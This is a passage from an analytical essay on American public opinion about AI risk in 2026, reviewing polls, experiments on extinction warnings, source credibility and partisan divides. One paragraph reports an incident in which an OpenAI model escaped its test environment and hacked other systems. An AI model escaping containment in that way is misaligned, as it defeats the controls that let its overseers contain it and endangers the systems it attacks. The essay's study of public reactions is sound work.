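It is unclear how much of this was due to Coxon and Hubinger. The previous poll in the series ended on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the two polls also span everything else that happened over the next five months, including the alarm about hacking and OpenAI's mathematical results. To isolate the effect of the resignation, a pollster would have needed to ask the question in the first week of September and again two weeks later.

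Many Americans were already worried about AI before the warnings. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37 percent in 2021. Earlier in 2026, Gallup had also found that attitudes were becoming less positive, especially among young adults. Opinion was similar after the warnings. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow".

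Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wording. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it (37 percent did in Pew's survey), so the share with a positive view shrank. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. A change in wording can therefore create a false trend even when it doesn't change which view is more common.

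SmarterArticles calls it puzzling that so many people expect AI to destroy humanity and so few do anything about it. It cites a London march against AI that drew about 300 people, but the march took place in February, so it cannot show how people responded to the September warnings. The Argument's poll is more relevant, although it also came before September. Only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Some people who fear extinction may think that nothing they do will prevent it, as Bet-David apparently did. Many others probably answered a pollster honestly but seldom thought about the question before or afterwards.

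## Experiments on how people respond to messages about AI risk

Polls cannot separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of other events in 2026, but an experimenter can measure a warning's effect by randomly choosing who reads it. Few researchers have done this with messages about AI risk, and some studies had no comparison group. These studies are still the best evidence on whether talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI already does, as critics again complained in September.

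### The distraction argument

Six days after Coxon resigned, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called extinction talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of the technology. Ball made the same complaint in a headline that day. It goes back at least to 2023, when an editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Lennard's version runs roughly like this:

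1. AI already does harm, for example through data centres and weapons.
2. Opposition to this harm is growing across party lines, as the fights over data centres and the bans on AI in classrooms show.
3. Talk of extinction draws attention away from the existing harm.
4. Technology executives profit if nobody deals with the existing harm.
5. So extinction talk serves the executives, whatever they believe.

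Lennard's argument does not depend on anyone lying, and she thinks speculating about the executives' beliefs is a waste of time. Her argument is therefore more careful than the marketing argument about Mythos, in which a company's motive was taken to show that its claim was false. Her suspicion about timing is weaker. She finds it telling that the executives spoke up just as opposition was growing, but they also spoke within days of Coxon's resignation, which gave them another reason to speak. She also mentions that AI shares had fallen amid the warnings, which is surprising if the warnings were a convenient distraction.

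The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is a claim about cause and effect. A warning could suit executives very well without distracting anybody.

### Headlines about extinction and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that premise in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing each sample for ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

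Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
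|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so the adjusted p-values are a stricter test.

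The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the question used a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer clear after adjustment. In February the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. Perhaps reading that AI is powerful enough to end the world makes it easier to believe that AI can take jobs.

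One result does support Lennard. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though this just missed the adjusted significance threshold. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. The estimate there was +0.11, with a likely range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as in May.

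In every group of the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. These differences remained large even among people shown the extinction headlines.

The article's title claims more than these results support, and its discussion repeats that extinction stories do not reduce concern about present harms. The results section reports only a lack of consistent evidence for distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" displacing alertness to present ones. The method also makes distraction hard to detect, because a questionnaire that asks about job losses makes people think about them again, even if they had stopped. An open question, such as "What worries you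 about AI?", would come closer to measuring what people have on their minds. In a newspaper, an extinction story also usually takes the place of another story, which might have been about data centres. A comparison with a group that read no headlines does not measure the effect of losing that other story.

The experiments also measured only individuals' concern. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but a congressional committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on water use. Foundations have fixed budgets, and editors have limited space on the front page. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) makes this version of the distraction argument, claiming that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Testing the claim would require counting hearings, grants and articles before and after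 a burst of warnings. The results could go either way, because a frightening warning might also persuade a committee to take up AI when it would otherwise have discussed another subject.

So the third premise is doubtful for the public and untested for institutions. Critics who say that extinction talk makes ordinary people indifferent to present harms should drop that claim or find better evidence for it.

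### Human-like language and a "Doomsday" packet

Another common worry is that describing language models as if they had minds changes what readers believe about them. Nguyen and Wischnewski counted how often news articles use such language, but a count cannot show whether it affects readers' beliefs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026.

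Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. The packets contained excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Hou and colleagues edited each packet into two versions with the same content. In one version of a passage, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version uses the phrase "the mechanisms behind them". Participants took a reading test after every article, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right.

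The study compared how far readers' opinions moved after each version. The 13 outcomes included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. Human-like wording in one short reading session therefore seems to matter little. However, the study tested neutral explanatory articles, and its result does not rule out a slow effect from years of reading about machines described as thinking.

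Hou and colleagues checked whether they got this null result simply because nothing could change people's opinions in under an hour. They gave a fifth group, of 97 people, a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, including one that compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. This group came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe.

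Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, the number of times better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was 147,324 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. Even a tiny change can produce a huge Bayes factor if enough people take part, but with only 97 readers, a factor of 147,324 implies a moderate average shift of roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

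The finding about safety testing is less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions before and after reading, always in the same order. A harder second set could have lowered the scores by itself. Any such difference cancelled out when the researchers compared the two wordings, because both groups answered the same two sets. For the Doomsday group, however, they measured only the change from before to after, although they could have compared its 97 members with the 718 people who read the other packets. The question about AI's overall effect on society was the same both times, so its much stronger result does not have this problem.

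Readers of the Doomsday packet became gloomier about AI in general, but some of their opinions barely changed. The evidence favoured no change in how they divided responsibility between users and developers, or in their overall expectations about AI replacing human work. The result was inconclusive on whether they grew more worried about people losing control of AI, the subject closest to an extinction warning.

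The Doomsday readers also used slightly more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and the paper treats 2.9 as weak evidence elsewhere. Either the number is a misprint or the evidence for this finding is weak.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

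Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how audience members estimated the risk from AI. Before and after the event, people used their phones to pick one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median answer rose from the range around 50 percent to the range around 70 percent.

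However, 61 percent of the 89 people did not change their answer, and the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median could move only in jumps because the answers came in ranges 20 points wide near the middle. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer when ranked from lowest to highest, so one person crossing the line at 60 percent could in principle have moved it from 50 to 70.

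| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

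The study had no control group, though the organisers could have created one by allocating seats by lottery and surveying the people who didn't get in. Even so, hardly anything else could have changed so many people's estimates of the chance of extinction within about an hour, so the event very probably caused the rise. It is much harder to say which part of the event did so. People may have found Soares's arguments convincing, noticed the mood in the room, or guessed which answer the organisers hoped to see.

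The audience was also unusual from the start, because it already put the risk near 50 percent. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers almost the same question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, their median answer was 5 percent. Since the audience already held this view and had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, its responses do not show how sceptical people would react. Only half of those present completed the surveys both before and after the event. Forty people answered only the first, and if the unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the true change was smaller.

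Newcomers changed their minds the most, which may reflect sensible learning, since people who already know an argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again. It could also mean that newcomers are easier to sway. The researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who had just changed their minds may have understated how much they knew before. The ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates, are too few to support any conclusion about experts.

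*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who were more familiar with AI safety concepts were also more worried. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, 41 percent agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term. This does not show that reading about safety research made them worried, because worried people are also more likely to read about it.

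Confidence rose at Harvard too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among people who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But an hour with one main speaker is a weak basis for that much extra confidence, and earlier experiments on nanotechnology suggest that people with a firm first opinion tend to interpret later evidence in its favour.

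Soares had an obvious interest in the result because he spoke at the event, wrote the book and co-wrote the study. He and Kestin nevertheless published the figures for people whose views didn't change and discussed most of these limits themselves. But their statement that such an event can "meaningfully shift risk perceptions" is a stronger causal claim than a before-and-after survey can support.

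### Which warnings people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to judge 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

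Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six. Messages about mental health scored poorly mainly because of one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message can greatly lower a theme's average, and that could have happened to extinction as well.

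Forced choices rank the 18 messages against each other but don't measure the absolute effect of any of them. There would be a first and a last place whether all the messages worked or none did. Without a group that saw no message, nobody can tell whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing, or neither. People are also poor judges of what will get them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

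The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy and political communication, including the Seismic Foundation, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They accept that extinction is a real danger, so they had reason to hope that the most alarming message would work. But they also had a strategy to recommend, and the ranking supports it.

Their explanation is less well supported than their ranking. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, citing terror management theory from psychology. About twenty laboratories failed to reproduce one of that theory's central experimental effects in a joint project that Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2022. A simpler explanation is that people can picture losing a job but not how a chatbot would kill everyone.

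Some later focus groups fit that explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which people reacted to a script as they listened. In July 2026, participants heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script was instead about the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed far-fetched in July now seemed plausible.

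The comparison was not randomised, and the new story was only one of several changes. The August script also included an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it left out a weak argument about AI making people dumber. The result is useful mainly as a reason to run a proper experiment. Engagious also found in July that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners for regulation may not need the extinction argument.

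### Does it matter who makes the claim?

If the July script failed with conservatives because of the three men it named, that would be source discounting. Very few researchers have tested for source discounting by changing only who makes a claim about AI.

The closest test with full results concerns AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,142 American adults. A control group read nothing, while the others read either that AI saves energy or that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Half the readers of each text saw it under a scientist's name and half as a journalist's report. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

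| | Credited to a scientist | Credited to a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are changes from the control group's average of 8.5. The text's claims made a large difference, while the messenger made almost none. The messenger had a clear effect on only one outcome, whether people preferred a fridge with AI in it, and that result could easily be due to chance because the researchers made so many comparisons.

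This is only a weak test of source discounting. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither speaker stood to gain from being believed, whereas a company praising its own product would.

A message's stated source can matter when readers have little else to judge it by. In a 2022 study, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries the same impressive-sounding nonsense, credited either to a physicist or to a spiritual leader. On average, people found the physicist more credible. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reuses the study's method on language models. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read public policy arguments labelled as the work of an AI or of a human expert. Most believed the labels, but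 the arguments shifted opinion by almost ten points whichever label they carried. Readers who can weigh an argument themselves have less need to know who made it, but lay readers can't assess claims about a secret model's abilities, so the source may matter more for those claims.

In a Chinese experiment, *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied how expert an online commentator on AI seemed and how emotional the commentary was. Emotional posts changed people's anxiety about AI however expert the commentator seemed. When the tone was negative, people thought AI was more useful after hearing from the more credible expert. This result is hard to explain and may be due to chance, since only 102 people took part.

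*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) comes from an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds reading a mock social media post about a danger of AI in April 2026. The post was credited at random to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. The deposit contains raw data and a description of the design, but no findings. About 106 people read the post credited to each speaker, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. All the posts were warnings. Some readers may take a warning from an AI company as an admission and others as advertising, and the two reactions could cancel out in the average.

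Surveys about trust are no substitute for experiments, because people can sincerely say they distrust AI companies and still believe the next company announcement they read. In one such survey, conducted for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, Americans named university researchers, international bodies and non-profit researchers among those they trusted for guidance on AI safety, and one in five trusted nobody.

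A better experiment would test two claims about the same imaginary AI model. One would make its developer look good by saying that the model can break into widely used software, and the other would make the developer look bad by saying that it usually fails to. For each claim, five groups would read an identical paragraph attributed to an AI company, a university, a government laboratory, a campaign group or an unnamed source, and a sixth group would read no claim. Everybody would then estimate the probability that the claim was true. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups would require about 400 people per group, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The twelve groups would need 4,800 people, the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited in June 2024.

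The comparison with the group that read no claim matters most. Sensible discounting could explain why readers believe the claim less when it comes from the company than when it comes from the university, but not why they think it less likely to be true than people who read nothing do. The researchers could also ask people how often such a company would make the claim if it were true and how often if it were false. Someone who starts out thinking the claim 20 percent likely and answers 90 and 30 percent, as in the earlier example, should end near 43 percent. If people consistently ended far below the figure their answers imply for companies, but not for campaigners with just as much at stake, that would be good evidence of bias.

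A further version of the experiment could add a sentence saying that outside auditors had confirmed the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for such audits, cites research from other industries finding that audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. The same probably holds for AI, but the experiment would measure how much credibility an honest company gains by letting outsiders check its work.

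### How long the effects last

None of the four main studies measured whether its effects lasted. Hoes and Gilardi barred people from taking part twice, so they did not test the same readers again. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience as the event ended, Hou and colleagues tested each person in a single session, and Trippenbach and colleagues collected all their answers over two days.

Research on other subjects is mixed on how long persuasion lasts. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues helped a campaign for governor of Texas randomise when and where its television advertisements ran. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect had gone within a week or so. Thomas Costello and colleagues found a much more durable effect in 2024, when people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI chatbot that answered their specific reasons. Their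 belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still that much lower two months later.

A headline about extinction resembles the advertisement more than the conversation, so its effect probably fades quickly unless another headline follows. The Harvard event gave people arguments and a chance to question the speaker, so its effect may have lasted longer. YouGov's figure for concern about extinction fell between April 2023 and late 2024, perhaps because the alarm had faded, or because people had used chatbots for a year without mishap. Researchers could separate these explanations by questioning the readers and the control group again after a month. If both groups had become calmer but the readers were still more worried than the control group, the warning would have had a lasting effect that a national poll would not show.

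## Republicans, Democrats and the reading of AI news

The effect of a single warning may fade within weeks, but politicians can repeat a party cue for years. American politicians long gave few clear cues about AI. Republicans worried about it more than Democrats did in 2021, the two parties were equally worried in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 Democrats worried more. Opinion therefore seems to be dividing along party lines, which never happened with nanotechnology, though most people in both parties still agree on several questions.

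### AI bills in the states, 2019 to 2022

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) investigated why AI was not a partisan issue at first. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They also followed four cases of AI regulation through hearings, debates and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

Most legislators in both parties wanted to act. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so the real gap between the parties on concern about these risks could have been 20 points. Legislators who cared about AI were probably more likely to reply.

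Two-thirds of the Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to think the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, both in police use (51 percent, compared with 18 percent of Republicans) and in autonomous weapons (65 percent, compared with 29 percent).

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight over a new technology: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part in the argument, and which existing policy area the proposal falls into. In Idaho the definition mattered most. A 2019 bill there concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and its first version required the software to be free of bias. One legislator denied that any such bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican, dropped that requirement but kept a rule letting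 the public inspect how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The trade association for bail insurers had helped draft the bill because software that sent more defendants home without bail threatened their business.

In Illinois, Republican opposition depended on the type of rule. In 2019, legislators from both parties backed a law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring employers to report applicants' race if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person.

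In Colorado, insurers and business groups opposed a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in policing and schools, and some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or attaching a new issue to whichever policy area makes it easiest to pass.

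The cases cannot show which trigger mattered most, because the two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and affected industries. All the bills also became law, so they may not represent bills that party conflict killed. Still, the cases suggest why a politician might react calmly to a report that hiring software is opaque but treat a report that it is racist as an attack. The parties have argued about racism for decades, while opaque hiring software is a fairly new problem.

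The parties continued to cooperate after ChatGPT's release. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have kept states from regulating AI. Political scientists reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that the vote matched the wishes of most Americans, who were wary of AI and wanted regulation.

### How the polls changed

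Pew found in 2021 and 2023 that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the gap had closed by June 2025. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 in 2023 and 51 in 2025, while concern among Republicans had fallen by nine points since 2023.

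In 2026, most polls found Democrats more worried than Republicans about AI. The table below compares Pew's earlier figures with results from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), YouGov's September poll for The Economist, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters.

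| What people said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop, 2023 figures | 46% | 59% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
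| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% |

These results can all be true because they come from different questions. Two people can agree that AI is developing too fast and still differ in how alarmed they are. If the September polls describe the same population, at least a quarter of Republicans think AI is developing too fast but would not call its risks very serious. Many of them probably consider the risks somewhat serious. A headline writer could honestly report agreement between the parties based on the "too fast" question, or a deep division based on the "very serious" question.

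Republicans' and Democrats' views of particular companies have also diverged. In the annual Axios Harris Poll on the reputations of well-known brands, published in May 2026, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened, but Anthropic's was only one point.

Voters had not settled which party they preferred on AI. On 15 September, Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. At the end of the month, Labow found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. When so many people trust neither party,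 a small change in wording or sample can change which party leads. Ortutay and Sanders reported that even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own was better equipped to handle AI.

### The race with China, scare tactics, corporate power and jobs

Trump and his advisers mostly frame AI as a race with China. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wanted to remove "a lot of red tape" so that American companies would win. People who accept this frame see a new American model as good news, and a warning about it matters less to them than the danger of falling behind.

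Concern about falling behind other countries can divide people who agree that AI is dangerous. A September Politico poll found that 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but respondents overall were split over whether to slow down if that meant possibly falling behind other countries. Trump's voters gave particular weight to staying ahead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). A Republican who opposes a slowdown may therefore take the warnings seriously but think that a Chinese lead would be worse.

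Sacks instead accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which shifted attention to the company's motives. He had a financial stake of his own, having invested in AI. His cue to Republicans became less clear over Mythos, when he complained about "scare tactics" but also urged people to take the threat seriously.

Critics of AI companies in both parties treat AI as an issue of corporate power. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that Americans were deciding whether AI was "a benefactor or a 'broligarchy'", meaning rule by a clique of male technology executives. House Democrats drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies if their share prices collapse. One of the harshest criticisms comes from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, who says that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and serves a rich and powerful elite.

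The jobs frame became more prominent as people's expectations worsened. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI.

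Age can explain little of the party difference in Axios's own figures, though Axios suggests it plays some part because young voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. Forty-two percent of Generation Z (the youngest adults) and 37 percent of baby boomers expected AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them. If the share of Generation Z among Democrats were ten percentage points higher and the share of baby boomers ten points lower, the Democratic average would rise by only half a point, compared with an eight-point gap between the parties on a similar question.

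News outlets make partisan framing stronger by selecting different facts. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which left-leaning outlets stressed the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning outlets promoted its security benefits and warned about abuses by foreign governments. Two careful readers could reach different conclusions because their outlets gave them different evidence.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and campaign money

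OpenAI's leaders gave Democrats some reasons to link the company with Trump. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, Sam Altman stood beside him at the White House for the announcement of a huge data-centre project. A federal filing later showed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a campaign group that supports Trump. More people probably saw a photograph of Altman with the president than heard about the donation.

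Anthropic's relations with the administration were much worse. Early in 2026 it infuriated the administration by refusing to lift safeguards that prevent the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios. Yet Anthropic's reputation was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats. If people simply followed their leaders, it should have become more popular with Democrats than with Republicans.

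Two effects may have cancelled out. Republicans had become more favourable to AI companies in general, but the dispute may have reduced that goodwill towards Anthropic, while Democrats may have liked the company for defying Trump. Alternatively, few people may have known about the dispute. Gottfried and colleagues report that in February only 6 percent of Americans used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, compared with 44 percent who used ChatGPT. A poll taken before and after the dispute could have distinguished these explanations.

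AI companies and their critics also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. By August the industry had put more than $100 million into campaigns, including more than $23 million from OpenAI and Anthropic in one Manhattan congressional race, according to 文化纵横's *最先拥抱AI的民主党，为何被AI反噬？* (2026), a Chinese essay on AI and American parties. Both figures are second-hand, and part of what the essay counts as OpenAI's money was probably Brockman's own. He and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were prominent backers of Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules on AI. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

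Democrats dominate Manhattan, so the contest that matters there is usually the Democratic primary. The two sides were fighting over which kind of Democrat would win, so their spending does not show a difference between the parties. The amount also does not show how much voters heard about AI, because advertisements funded by an industry may not mention it. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's campaign group, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in California, on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency.

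### Following leaders

Party supporters may take their opinions about AI from politicians, and leading Democrats talked more about technology in 2026. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes an analysis of 21 Democrats who might run for president. Between January and mid-October, their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. The research firm Upswing did the analysis for Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation and would like politicians to think the subject wins votes. Many of the press releases were about data centres or banning phones in schools, so the count does not measure warnings about AI itself.

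The timing limits how much these leaders can explain, because concern among Democrats had already risen by 20 points between 2021 and June 2025, before the increase that Upswing measured. Democratic politicians may have followed their voters at first and influenced them later. Trump could also have influenced Democrats much earlier, since people can react to a politician they dislike by opposing whatever he promotes.

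Naming politicians in a survey question about AI can greatly widen the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the same survey, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, a gap of 65 points. The researchers stress that this was the smallest gap among the issues they tested. Judging a politician is different from judging AI, so the extra 41 points do not measure how far party loyalty distorts beliefs about the technology.

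Many Republicans do not support Trump's AI policy. *Trump and AI* found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and that 73 percent put safety ahead of innovation. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours tighter regulation, found that 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, said in Politico's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

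Some Republicans may not know what the cue is. Forty-two percent of Republicans thought Trump prioritized innovation, but 28 percent thought he prioritized safety, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. A Republican who wants safety and likes Trump may assume that he wants it too. Other Republican leaders have also sent a different message, especially Florida governor Ron DeSantis, who supports state regulation.

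### Values and trust

Republicans and Democrats could also disagree because they have different priorities, without either side misjudging the evidence. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were more likely to consider economic growth and competition with countries like China highly important goals for AI policy, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm.

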